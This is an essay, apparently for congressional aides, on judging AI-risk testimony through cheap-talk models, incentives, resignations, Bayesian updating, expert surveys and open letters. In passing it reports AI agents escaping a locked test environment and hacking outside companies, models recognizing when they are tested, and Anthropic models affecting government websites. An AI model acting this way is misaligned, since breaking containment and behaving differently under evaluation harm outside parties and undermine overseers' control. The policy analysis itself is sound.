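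The best question an aide can ask a visiting expert is "What have you got most wrong about AI?", followed by a request for the full list of their dated predictions. Todd's article is a fair example of a good answer. He printed his forecast that AI had only a 7 percent chance of solving a famous mathematics problem by the end of 2027 next to the forecasts that held up. An expert who has never written down a prediction may still be right about the danger, but the aide has no track record to judge.

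## Reading interests

Almost everyone who has worked with the newest AI models has a stake in AI legislation, but an aide still has to listen to them. Their motives matter little when she can check their claims. It is harder to judge claims that nobody outside a company can verify, such as a chief executive's belief that the next model could be dangerous.

### What a biased speaker can still convey

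Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) shows how much a listener can learn from cheap talk when the speaker's goals differ slightly from her own.

Suppose the risk from a new AI model is a number between 0 and 1. A company scientist knows the number, but the aide starts out thinking every value equally likely. The aide wants the strictness of the rules to equal the risk. The scientist always wants it to be 0.1 higher, and the aide knows this. For each of them, the penalty is the square of the distance between the actual strictness and the strictness they want.

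If she believed exact numbers, the scientist would add 0.1 to each one. She would learn to subtract 0.1, he would start adding 0.2, and soon the numbers would be useless to her. She can still believe him if he says only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3." Her best response is the middle of the range she hears, which is 0.15 for "below 0.3" and 0.65 for "above 0.3." If he knows that the risk is exactly 0.3, he wants a response of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so either message suits him equally. If the risk is lower, he prefers 0.15, and if it is higher, he prefers 0.65, so he has no reason to lie.

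He can't credibly convey more than two ranges. The same condition applies at each boundary, so every range must be wider than the one below it by four times the gap between speaker and listener, or 0.4 in this case. Ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale, which has a length of 1, but three ranges would need more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2. With a gap of only 0.01 he could credibly convey seven ranges, and with a gap of 0.25 or more he could convey nothing.

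The rough message still cuts the aide's average squared error by 63 percent compared with always choosing 0.5. Because this scientist leans toward caution, the aide learns more from "below 0.3" than from "above 0.3," which covers most of the scale. If he instead wanted a response 0.1 lower than she did, the line would fall at 0.7 and "above 0.7" would be the more precise message.

So an aide hearing an AI company warn about its own products needs to know which way the company is biased, and people disagree about that. The model also assumes that the speaker knows the true risk, which no AI company does.

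### Three ways to read a company's warning

Some people believe AI companies' warnings for the same reason most people would believe a drug maker that called its best-selling pill dangerous, which is that the announcement would cost the company money. Others think the companies want rules that shut out rivals, or that the warnings are advertising for a product powerful enough to be frightening.

| Reading | What one would expect to see |
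|---|---|
| Statement against interest | The company asks for rules that cost it at least as much as its rivals, and promptly reports its own failures |
| Bid to shut out rivals | Low thresholds, high fixed costs, and protection from state laws and lawsuits |
| Advertising | Dramatic general warnings, with few specific rules attached |

Critics usually call the bid to shut out rivals "regulatory capture," a term that strictly means an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates. The worry is reasonable because many compliance costs are fixed. A $5 million audit would equal 0.01 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, and 10 percent for one that takes in $50 million.

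Advertising explains AI companies' warnings less well than it used to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a call for a slowdown in September 2026. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was then winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and talking up a $30 trillion market. Warning about the power of its product might have helped it with investors. But the warnings were poorly received in Washington, where lawmakers and White House advisers told Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, that AI leaders were a political liability. She also cited a poll in which most Americans thought AI was bad for society. A company that only wanted publicity would probably have changed its message by now.

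A reputation for caution also helps with recruiting. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Skilled researchers are scarce and expensive, so even a sincere warning from Anthropic has some commercial value.

A warning can be sincere and also serve the interests of the person giving it. A chief executive may worry about his company's models while its lobbyists draft a bill that benefits the company.

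### Sam Altman in 2023, 2025 and 2026

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. He also said he owned no equity in OpenAI. At a Commerce Committee hearing on May 8, 2025, Senator Cruz asked him how harmful it would be to follow Europe and require government approval in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous."

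The two answers don't flatly contradict each other, since someone could want licenses for a few very dangerous systems and still object to a heavy-handed approval process. But a license is a form of advance approval. AI models also became far more capable in the two years between the hearings, which should have strengthened the case for licensing if danger was the reason for it.

The rivalry reading fits somewhat better. OpenAI had a large lead in the spring of 2023, and a licensing agency might have protected it. By 2025 several companies had caught up, so a slow approval process would have hurt OpenAI as much as anyone. But Altman had told senators at a 2023 hearing that new rules shouldn't stop smaller companies and open-source projects from innovating, which would be an odd request if he wanted to shut them out. A month after that hearing, Time reported that OpenAI had been lobbying to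 weaken the European Union's AI law, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply wanted regulation.

Politics may be the best explanation. In 2023 senators of both parties were alarmed about ChatGPT and wanted to hear about safeguards. By May 2025 Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the senator asking the question disliked regulation. In September 2026, with Congress alarmed again, OpenAI emailed some offices urging them to pass safety legislation, and its chief lobbyist called for mandatory national requirements, as LaCasse reported. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on November 30 Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

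If a speaker's position tracks his audience's mood this closely, his latest statement is weak evidence about the risk. Altman may have believed all three positions when he took them, and there is nothing wrong with changing one's mind. An aide would learn more from the reason he gave for each change than from the change itself. She could also ask OpenAI for the number of the bill it supports. According to Curi, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and computer scientist, told readers of a company post that OpenAI's proposals were vague and that the company ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating.

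### Dario Amodei and David Sacks

Amodei has moved toward stricter limits on AI development. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argued that disclosure rules were no longer enough. It called for independent testing of the most powerful models, based on how the government certifies aircraft, and for government power to block unsafe ones. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on companies to slow down. His November essay outlined a law requiring risk assessments, audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and a delay before a new model could help build the next one.

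David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, replied that the November plan was "regulatory capture." He wrote that "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. He had been making the same argument for months. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reported that he said in July that labeling Chinese open models as stolen technology would devastate American developers who build on them, and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition."

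Sacks's best evidence is the threshold in an Anthropic-written bill that was circulating on Capitol Hill in October. The bill treated models as frontier systems if their training used more than 10^25 calculations. Sacks wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He said the leading models use roughly 100 times as much, about 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). California's vetoed SB 1047 had set its main threshold at 10^26 in 2024, so Anthropic's was ten times lower two years later, although the industry keeps using more computing power.

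The low threshold fits poorly with Amodei's repeated statements, noted by Lawfare, that rules should spare smaller companies that aren't at the frontier. But there are innocent explanations for it. The drafters may have copied it from the European Union's AI law, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk at 10^25. Safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and strip of safeguards.

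The same draft would have overridden state AI laws, a step Anthropic had broadly opposed. One of the company's senior policy officials later walked back parts of the bill, and Anthropic said that it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed rigorous federal rules. Amodei's November essay states his position more clearly. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages saying that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking protection from competitors and courts would be unlikely to propose either. An aide who heard only about the October draft would form a quite different opinion of Anthropic from one who read only the November essay.

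She can test the regulatory capture interpretation by drafting an amendment that raises the threshold to 10^26 or 10^27. If Anthropic accepts it, Sacks's argument is much weaker. If Anthropic objects, it should be able to explain what dangerous things a model below the new threshold could do. She should also check whether a business that customizes someone else's large model inherits the original developer's duties, because Sacks's point about small custom models depends on that.

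*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) covers a different objection, which Sacks raised in September when he asked why AI companies needed government permission to slow down. They don't, but a company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals, which wouldn't happen if they all paused together. Anthropic's conduct fits this. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop its successor, but Anthropic has promised to wait only 14 days on its own.

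Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (how reliably it pursues the aims its makers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. Delay is also expensive because the company has committed $417 billion to future leases for computing power and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word for why it delayed, and a shortage of chips or an engineering problem would look the same to them. The evaluators it has let inside would be the people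 to ask.

A speed limit also favors whoever is ahead when it starts. Amodei's proposal would therefore hurt Anthropic if the company would otherwise extend its lead and help it if it would otherwise be overtaken, and nobody can say which is more likely.

Specific admissions are harder to make than general warnings, and Anthropic's record on them is weaker. Amodei attended a meeting with Trump in late September but did not mention safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on October 8 and published a post the following evening. One official complained to Curi that the company had been "hiding the ball." Anthropic said it briefed the White House and the agencies once it had finished reviewing the incidents.

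Even if Sacks is right about the motive, the danger could still be real. If tobacco companies favored advertising bans because the bans froze market shares, that would not have made cigarettes any safer. Kahn (2026) argues in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture, since plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Capture is a reason to read the bill closely and change it, but an aide can learn very little from it about whether an AI system could escape its developer's control.

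### Everyone else has interests too

Sacks came to government from venture capital, which makes money when startups grow. Investors in small AI companies lose from almost any fixed compliance cost, so one would expect them to oppose a safety bill whether the danger is large or small. An aide would have more reason to listen to an investor who said that one of his own companies ought to be regulated.

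Companies that publish open models have a similar but stronger stake, because they can't recall a model once others have downloaded it. Startups that build on those models share this stake. Sacks mentioned two American companies, Thinking Machines and Cursor, that had trained their own systems on a Chinese open model. Companies like these can speak with authority about what a rule would do to their business, but they have little incentive to look hard for ways criminals might use the same model.

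Safety nonprofits often escape this kind of scrutiny because they have no product. But they depend on donors, and a group whose donors worry about catastrophe would struggle to announce that it had stopped worrying. Some donors also have commercial ties. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who has funded much AI safety work, also led Anthropic's first big investment round. A nonprofit's staff may have financial interests too. In 2024 critics of SB 1047 noticed that Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety backed the bill, had co-founded a company that tests AI systems and might have gained customers from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake and challenged investors who opposed the bill to do the same.

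Academics have more freedom than any of these people to say what they think. But many need grants, and some rely on AI companies for access to models, computing time, consulting work or jobs for their students. Researchers who study bias and researchers who study catastrophe compete for the same money and attention, so each group has some reason to downplay the other's subject. Professors also lose little if they are wrong about AI risk in a Senate briefing.

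An aide can usefully ask what any speaker would lose by saying the opposite. If the speaker would lose a job, a donor or an investment, the aide learns little from the statement beyond the speaker's position.

### A resignation

Talk is weak evidence because anyone can produce it. A costly signal is an act, such as giving up a job or money, that would not be worthwhile for someone who did not believe the claim.

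On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). He told Mills (2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*) that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six before they owned any of their shares. He would have reached six months around November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time.

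This is better evidence than Amodei's essays, because a person who thought the danger was nonsense would normally have waited two months. Mills noted that people who left other companies over safety, particularly Google, did so after years of work and presumably already owned their shares.

Coxon gave up less than the headline suggested, though. He still owned shares in OpenAI. He had worked at Anthropic only briefly, and a researcher with his experience can find another well-paid job. His post drew more than 115 million views, and some people would give up a lot for that much attention. But his OpenAI shares would lose value if Congress took his advice, which makes his warning more credible.

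An aide also needs to separate what Coxon believes from what he knows. His resignation is good evidence that he is sincere, but how much it supports his view depends on what he had seen. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he was worried about what pressure to race would do in future. Much of what he described, such as AI models recognizing when someone is testing them and the summer's break-ins by AI agents, was already public. If he had left because of a secret test result, outsiders would learn something new from his departure. Instead, he saw much the same evidence as other specialists, but from closer up, and was alarmed enough to quit.

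Two days after the post, Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported lawmakers' calls for new rules, and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. People close to the talks between Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune said the resignation had largely motivated the bill. Senate offices seldom write a bipartisan bill in two days, so the resignation more likely sped up work that had already begun, and the talks soon stalled. The people who credited Coxon also had reason to prefer a dramatic story to one about months of dull negotiation.

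### Working out how much to move

The likelihood ratio shows how much each kind of evidence should change an aide's estimate. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the danger of losing control of AI is serious, which is odds of 1 to 4. This number and the others here are invented.

An AI company might warn the public 80 times in 100 if the danger were serious. It might still do so 60 times in 100 if the danger were not serious, because warnings can also serve its interests. The ratio is 80 to 60, or about 1.33. Multiplying her odds of 1 to 4 by 1.33 gives 1.33 to 4, or a 25 percent probability that the danger is serious.

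Now suppose she had one particular researcher in mind before anything happened. The probability that he would give up his shares and quit over safety is 1 in 100 if the danger is serious and 1 in 1,000 if it is not, a ratio of 10. If he quits, her odds that the danger is serious become 10 to 4, a probability of 71 percent.

But nobody in Congress had Coxon in mind beforehand. They heard of him *because* he resigned. If 3,000 researchers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of quitting over a danger that isn't serious, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will quit. If the danger is serious, at least one resignation is practically certain.

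| What the aide learns | If serious | If not serious | Likelihood ratio | Her 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company warns about its own product | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% |
| A researcher she chose in advance quits | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 71% |
| At least one of 3,000 researchers quits | About 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 21% |

She can recover much of the lost information by counting the resignations. On these numbers she should expect about 30 if the danger is serious and 3 if it isn't. Twelve or more would favor the serious view, and fewer would count against it, however moving each letter was.

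That result depends heavily on the guess that a serious danger makes people ten times as likely to quit, and that guess may well be wrong. Worried researchers often stay because they think they can help. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. He kept his job. If a serious danger only doubled the expected number of resignations, from 3 to 6, then six departures would raise the aide's estimate from 20 percent to 44 percent, and three would lower it to 9 percent.

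Safety resignations are hard to count. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names Geoffrey Hinton, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever as earlier insiders who had raised the alarm, but they left Google and OpenAI, not Anthropic, in 2023 and 2024. *Second Anthropic Researcher Abruptly Quits* (Becker, 2026) reports another departure from Anthropic within days of Coxon's. The first may have prompted the second, which would make the pair weaker evidence of a surge than two independent departures. A fair comparison would use the same definition of a safety resignation each year and divide by the number of researchers. The companies have those figures, and a committee could ask for them.

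### Objections to trusting sacrifice

This calculation applies only to the act of resigning, so it needn't be an excuse to ignore a brave person. If Coxon has specific evidence, the aide should judge that evidence, regardless of how many of his colleagues quit.

A more serious problem is that AI safety companies attract worried people. If Anthropic recruits researchers who care about catastrophe, some will leave in protest whatever the risk, so we should expect more resignations there than at a company that hires for other reasons. The news also covers only one kind of departure. A researcher who quits because he thinks the danger is exaggerated will not get 115 million views, and may not post at all.

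Relying on costly signals also favors experts who have something to give up. A skeptical professor has no shares to forfeit and no obvious way to suffer for believing that things will probably be fine. Someone who left a well-funded career in AI safety because the evidence changed his mind would send an equally good signal in the other direction. An aide should look for such people, because nobody will introduce them to her.

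### Staging a sacrifice

Once aides reward sacrifice, people will learn to look as if they have made one. A researcher can resign the week after his shares vest, with a better job already arranged, or when he was about to lose his job anyway. A company can describe an unavoidable delay as voluntary, or pledge a sum that sounds enormous but is trivial next to its revenue. In his June essay, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's proposals and called them first steps "to signal our seriousness," but gave no figure.

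The aide can usually find out by asking for dates and amounts. About a person, she needs to know when the shares vested, what he still owns, who employs him next and whether anyone helped with the publicity. About a company, she needs to know the original schedule and how much money was lost, preferably from someone the company doesn't pay. Securities filings help because investors can sue a company that misleads them. They are less helpful for judging claims about danger, because investors sue over risks a company left out and hardly ever over risks it exaggerated.

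A signal is costly if the person expected to lose something when he acted, even if he later escaped the loss. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, expecting to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI let former employees keep their shares. His refusal was still a costly signal, because he could not have known that the company would relent. An OpenAI employee who refuses to sign now gives up much less.

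## Counting experts

An aide can't tell from one resignation how most AI researchers see the danger, so visitors often bring her a number, such as a thousand employees who signed a letter or the half of researchers who see at least a 10 percent chance of disaster. She can read it quickly and repeat it to her boss without knowing how a neural network works. Relying on it also feels like deferring to science rather than to a lobbyist. Sometimes that is right, but it depends on how the people counted reached their views and who is missing from the count.

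### How much a crowd knows

Suppose eleven experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70 percent chance of being right. If they work independently, so that one expert's mistake makes another's no more likely, a majority will be right about 92 percent of the time. If ten of them repeat what the eleventh said, all eleven are right or wrong together, and the majority is right only 70 percent of the time.

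The gap is wider when the experts are unanimous. A yes from an expert like this has a likelihood ratio of 70 to 30, or 2.33. Eleven independent yeses multiply the aide's odds by 2.33 eleven times, or by about 11,000 in total, while eleven yeses from one source multiply them by 2.33 only once. If she began at 50–50, she should end up almost certain in the first case and 70 percent confident in the second, although she would see eleven names in both.

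Most real groups lie somewhere between. When experts estimate a number, each one's error has a part that the others share and a part that is the expert's own. Averaging cancels the individual parts and leaves the shared part untouched. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, then *n* experts carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent ones:

| Experts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
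|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand averaged estimates are worth about two independent ones, and a million would be worth no more.

The formula concerns shared errors rather than agreement, since good experts often agree because they are right. Agreement among experts who rely on the same source can still count as evidence, provided somebody checked the source. Suppose a paper has a 70 percent chance of being right, and a second expert endorses every correct paper but rejects half of the incorrect ones. Her endorsement raises the chance to 82 percent. Endorsements from ten people who would have endorsed the paper whether or not it was right leave the chance at 70 percent. A visitor who cites ten supporters should therefore be able to say which of them tried to prove the claim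 wrong.

Adding experts can make the majority less likely to be right. If each expert is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of eleven independent experts is right just 25 percent of the time. The people who underestimated AI in the 2022 forecasting tournament probably shared a mistake, and adding more forecasters like them would not have fixed it.

### What the surveys asked

The best-known figures on researchers' fears come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023 the team emailed everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 and kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people who cared about risk. Of 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about "human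 extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

| Cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Researchers asked about extinction from losing control of AI gave a median probability twice as high as those asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one way the second could happen and so can't be more likely. Wording moved their other forecasts even more. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* they gave the same chance by 2116.

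The answers also varied widely, which is why the mean is about three times the median on the basic question. A visitor could truthfully report that the typical researcher puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent, that the average is 16 percent, or that between 38 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance. Another could truthfully report that 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. An aide who hears one of these figures should ask for the others.

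Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the criticism that the survey may have leaned toward alarm. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the group that runs it. She noted that people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so worried specialists can't have produced that figure by responding in large numbers. But someone who has hardly considered the question may write 5 percent to mean "unlikely, but who knows." Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

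An aide could count only the experts who have thought hard about AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may seek out the arguments. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish these explanations, so an aide shouldn't assume that the informed minority is the better guide.

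AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote the FAQ. Newer surveys by other groups asked different questions.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online to answer the question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk, against 11 percent for malicious use, 10 percent for misuse and 9 percent for misinformation. The paper appeared in March 2026, but the researchers collected the answers in the summer of 2024. The 7.6 percent response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4,260 responses they analyzed are 4.3 percent of the invitations.

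Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers in its title that the survey "suggests not." That doesn't follow, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. In the 2023 survey, false information was also the scenario that most often drew serious concern, at 86 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment and unspecified safety problems separately from existential risk. Even combined with existential risk, these make up at most 12 percent of answers.

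*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more alarming result. Its 272 specialists judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, thresholds far below extinction. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already caused that much damage each year.

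The specialists were not a random sample. Of the 826 people whom the team invited and could track, 20 percent took part, and others nominated themselves through a public form. They rated only the risks they knew about, which the team concedes may be the ones that worry them most. They answered in three rounds and saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons in between. This procedure, the Delphi method, lets people correct misunderstandings but makes their answers less independent. The final agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among 272 people who had answered independently, unless the specialists exchanged good reasons.

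An advocate could also misuse the 18 risks by treating them as independent. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated and that nobody estimated the combined chance.

The most recent survey, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), draws on answers collected between April 30 and July 15 from 111 people in national security (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Seventy-two percent ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats to the United States. These people are well placed to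 judge threats and how governments respond to them, but less so to judge whether a model will escape control. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey.

Two other results show that a total means little without a description of who was counted. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked almost the same extinction question of a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject. The median answer was about 50 percent, ten times the researchers' figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked the 2023 question of 241 AI models, a larger panel than most human ones. But a limited number of developers made those models and trained them on much of the same text, probably including news reports of the 2023 survey.

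Even careful forecasters can mislabel a result. Comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describe how the organizers of the expert panel on AI corrected a report that seemed to give a 23 percent chance of rapid progress by 2030. The figure was actually the experts' guess at what share of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the closest match to what had happened. An aide who uses a survey figure should copy the question into her memo along with the answer.

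### What a signature means

In May 2023 many of the best-known people in AI, including Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Amodei, signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). LeCun did not sign. The signatures gave legislative aides clear evidence against any claim that no serious AI scientist feared extinction.

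The statement's brevity helped it attract signers but limits what it can prove. It gave no probability, date or policy, so someone who thought the risk was 1 percent and someone who thought it was 50 percent could both sign. Altman signed it, and two years later he opposed advance government approval. An aide who hears that its signers support a particular bill should ask which of them have endorsed that bill.

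"Pacing the Frontier," published on July 28, 2026, had a narrower group of signers and a more specific request. The signers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers on the first day, all at companies building frontier models. The total had passed 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2.

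A slowdown could cost these people money, so their letter is good evidence that concern about the pace of AI is common inside the companies. It is weaker evidence that the danger is imminent, because the signers did not ask for a slowdown now. Signing was also a much smaller sacrifice than resigning would have been. Amodei signed, and OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, so few employees of those companies had reason to fear for their jobs. Some may have felt it would look odd not to sign.

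The signers had also just lived through the same event. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally." If the break-in moved most of the signers, an aide who has already taken it into account should give little weight to each extra name. She could ask a few signers whether anything else they saw at work, and can describe without breaching confidentiality, led them to sign.

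The letter also can't show how many employees read it and declined to sign. Its 1,134 signatures would be close to a consensus if 1,500 people had seen it, but less than 4 percent of them if 30,000 had.

### A report by a hundred experts

More than 100 experts contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the evidence. Countries at the 2023 AI summit in Bletchley, England, asked for the series. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development each nominated someone to an advisory panel for this edition, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Governments have more control over the best-known climate change reports, whose summaries they approve line by line. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, the British government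 commissioned the AI report and its AI Security Institute housed the secretariat. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Australia's Department of Industry, so a visitor who says it endorses a bill is wrong.

The series describes disagreement among experts without taking a vote. The first edition, in January 2025, explained that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. It did not give the proportion of experts who held each view. Contributing to a report also does not mean agreeing with every sentence in it.

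A report by 100 people who read and correct one another's drafts is closer to a single opinion that many people have checked than to 100 independent opinions. On a technical question, this is often more useful to an aide than a poll. The report's weakness is that it came out in February 2026, five months before the July break-ins. An aide can still use it as a starting point and ask each visitor which findings they reject and what evidence has appeared since.

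### Manufactured doubt

Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway's *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) describes how a few scientists helped industries make settled questions look open. In the 1950s, as evidence grew that smoking caused cancer, American tobacco companies worked with a public relations firm to set up a committee that funded research and publicized whatever remained uncertain. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo, "Doubt is our product." The companies only needed the scientific argument to seem unresolved.

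Some of the same people later disputed global warming. Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, directed a research program for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds and then wrote a letter promoting a petition against limits on greenhouse gases. The petition gathered more than 31,000 signatures from Americans with science degrees. By the organizers' count, 39 of the signers were climatologists.

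A hearing with one witness on each side can unintentionally make a field divided 95 to 5 look evenly split. An AI company that wanted to delay a bill could pay for a few papers questioning a well-established fact, such as that AI agents broke into outside companies in July. An aide should be suspicious of skeptics who turn up repeatedly on unrelated subjects, take money from someone who gains from delay, or repeat a claim after others have refuted it.

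Advocates can also misuse the comparison with tobacco by calling every skeptic a merchant of doubt, which is an attempt to exclude one side of a real dispute. In the 2023 survey, researchers disagreed widely about whether AI could cause extinction, so a scientist who doubts it is not manufacturing a controversy. Tobacco companies denied that their products caused harm, while several leading AI companies warn that theirs could.

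### Manufactured agreement

An organizer can easily collect an impressive number of signatures without much agreement. If 20,000 people are qualified to sign a letter and the organizer can reach them all, 1,000 signatures are available whether 10 percent agree or 80 percent do, so reaching 1,000 is almost no evidence of how widely the field agrees. An aide can ask the organizer how many people received the letter, who refused, and whether the text became vaguer to win more support. Absences are sometimes public. Willison noticed that Anthropic was missing from an earlier letter on open models, and the company published its own position three days later.

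Letters from constituents used to be harder to fake in bulk because a person had to write each one. When the Federal Communications Commission invited public input on its internet rules in 2017, an organized campaign on one side submitted more than 8 million comments, and a college student on the other used a script to submit 7 million. The fraud was easy to spot, since only 6 percent of the 21.7 million comments were unique.

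The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI would remove that clue, as they explain in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020 they had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, on the letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, some written by students and some by the model, and compared how often the offices replied to each kind.

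Legislators replied to letters written by people only about 2 percentage points more often than to letters written by GPT-3. Reply rates were almost identical on gun control and health care. GPT-3's letters got slightly more replies on education, though that could be chance, and their reply rate was about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. A reply doesn't prove that anyone believed the letter, and none of the letters concerned AI. But GPT-3 is now a very old model, and current models would seldom make some of its mistakes, such as a "single father" named Rebecca.

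Campaigns have since used the technique to try to influence real decisions. In 2025 Southern California's air quality regulator rejected limits on gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 opposing comments. The Los Angeles Times later reported that an advocacy platform using AI had generated many of them. When the agency contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they had not written the comments.

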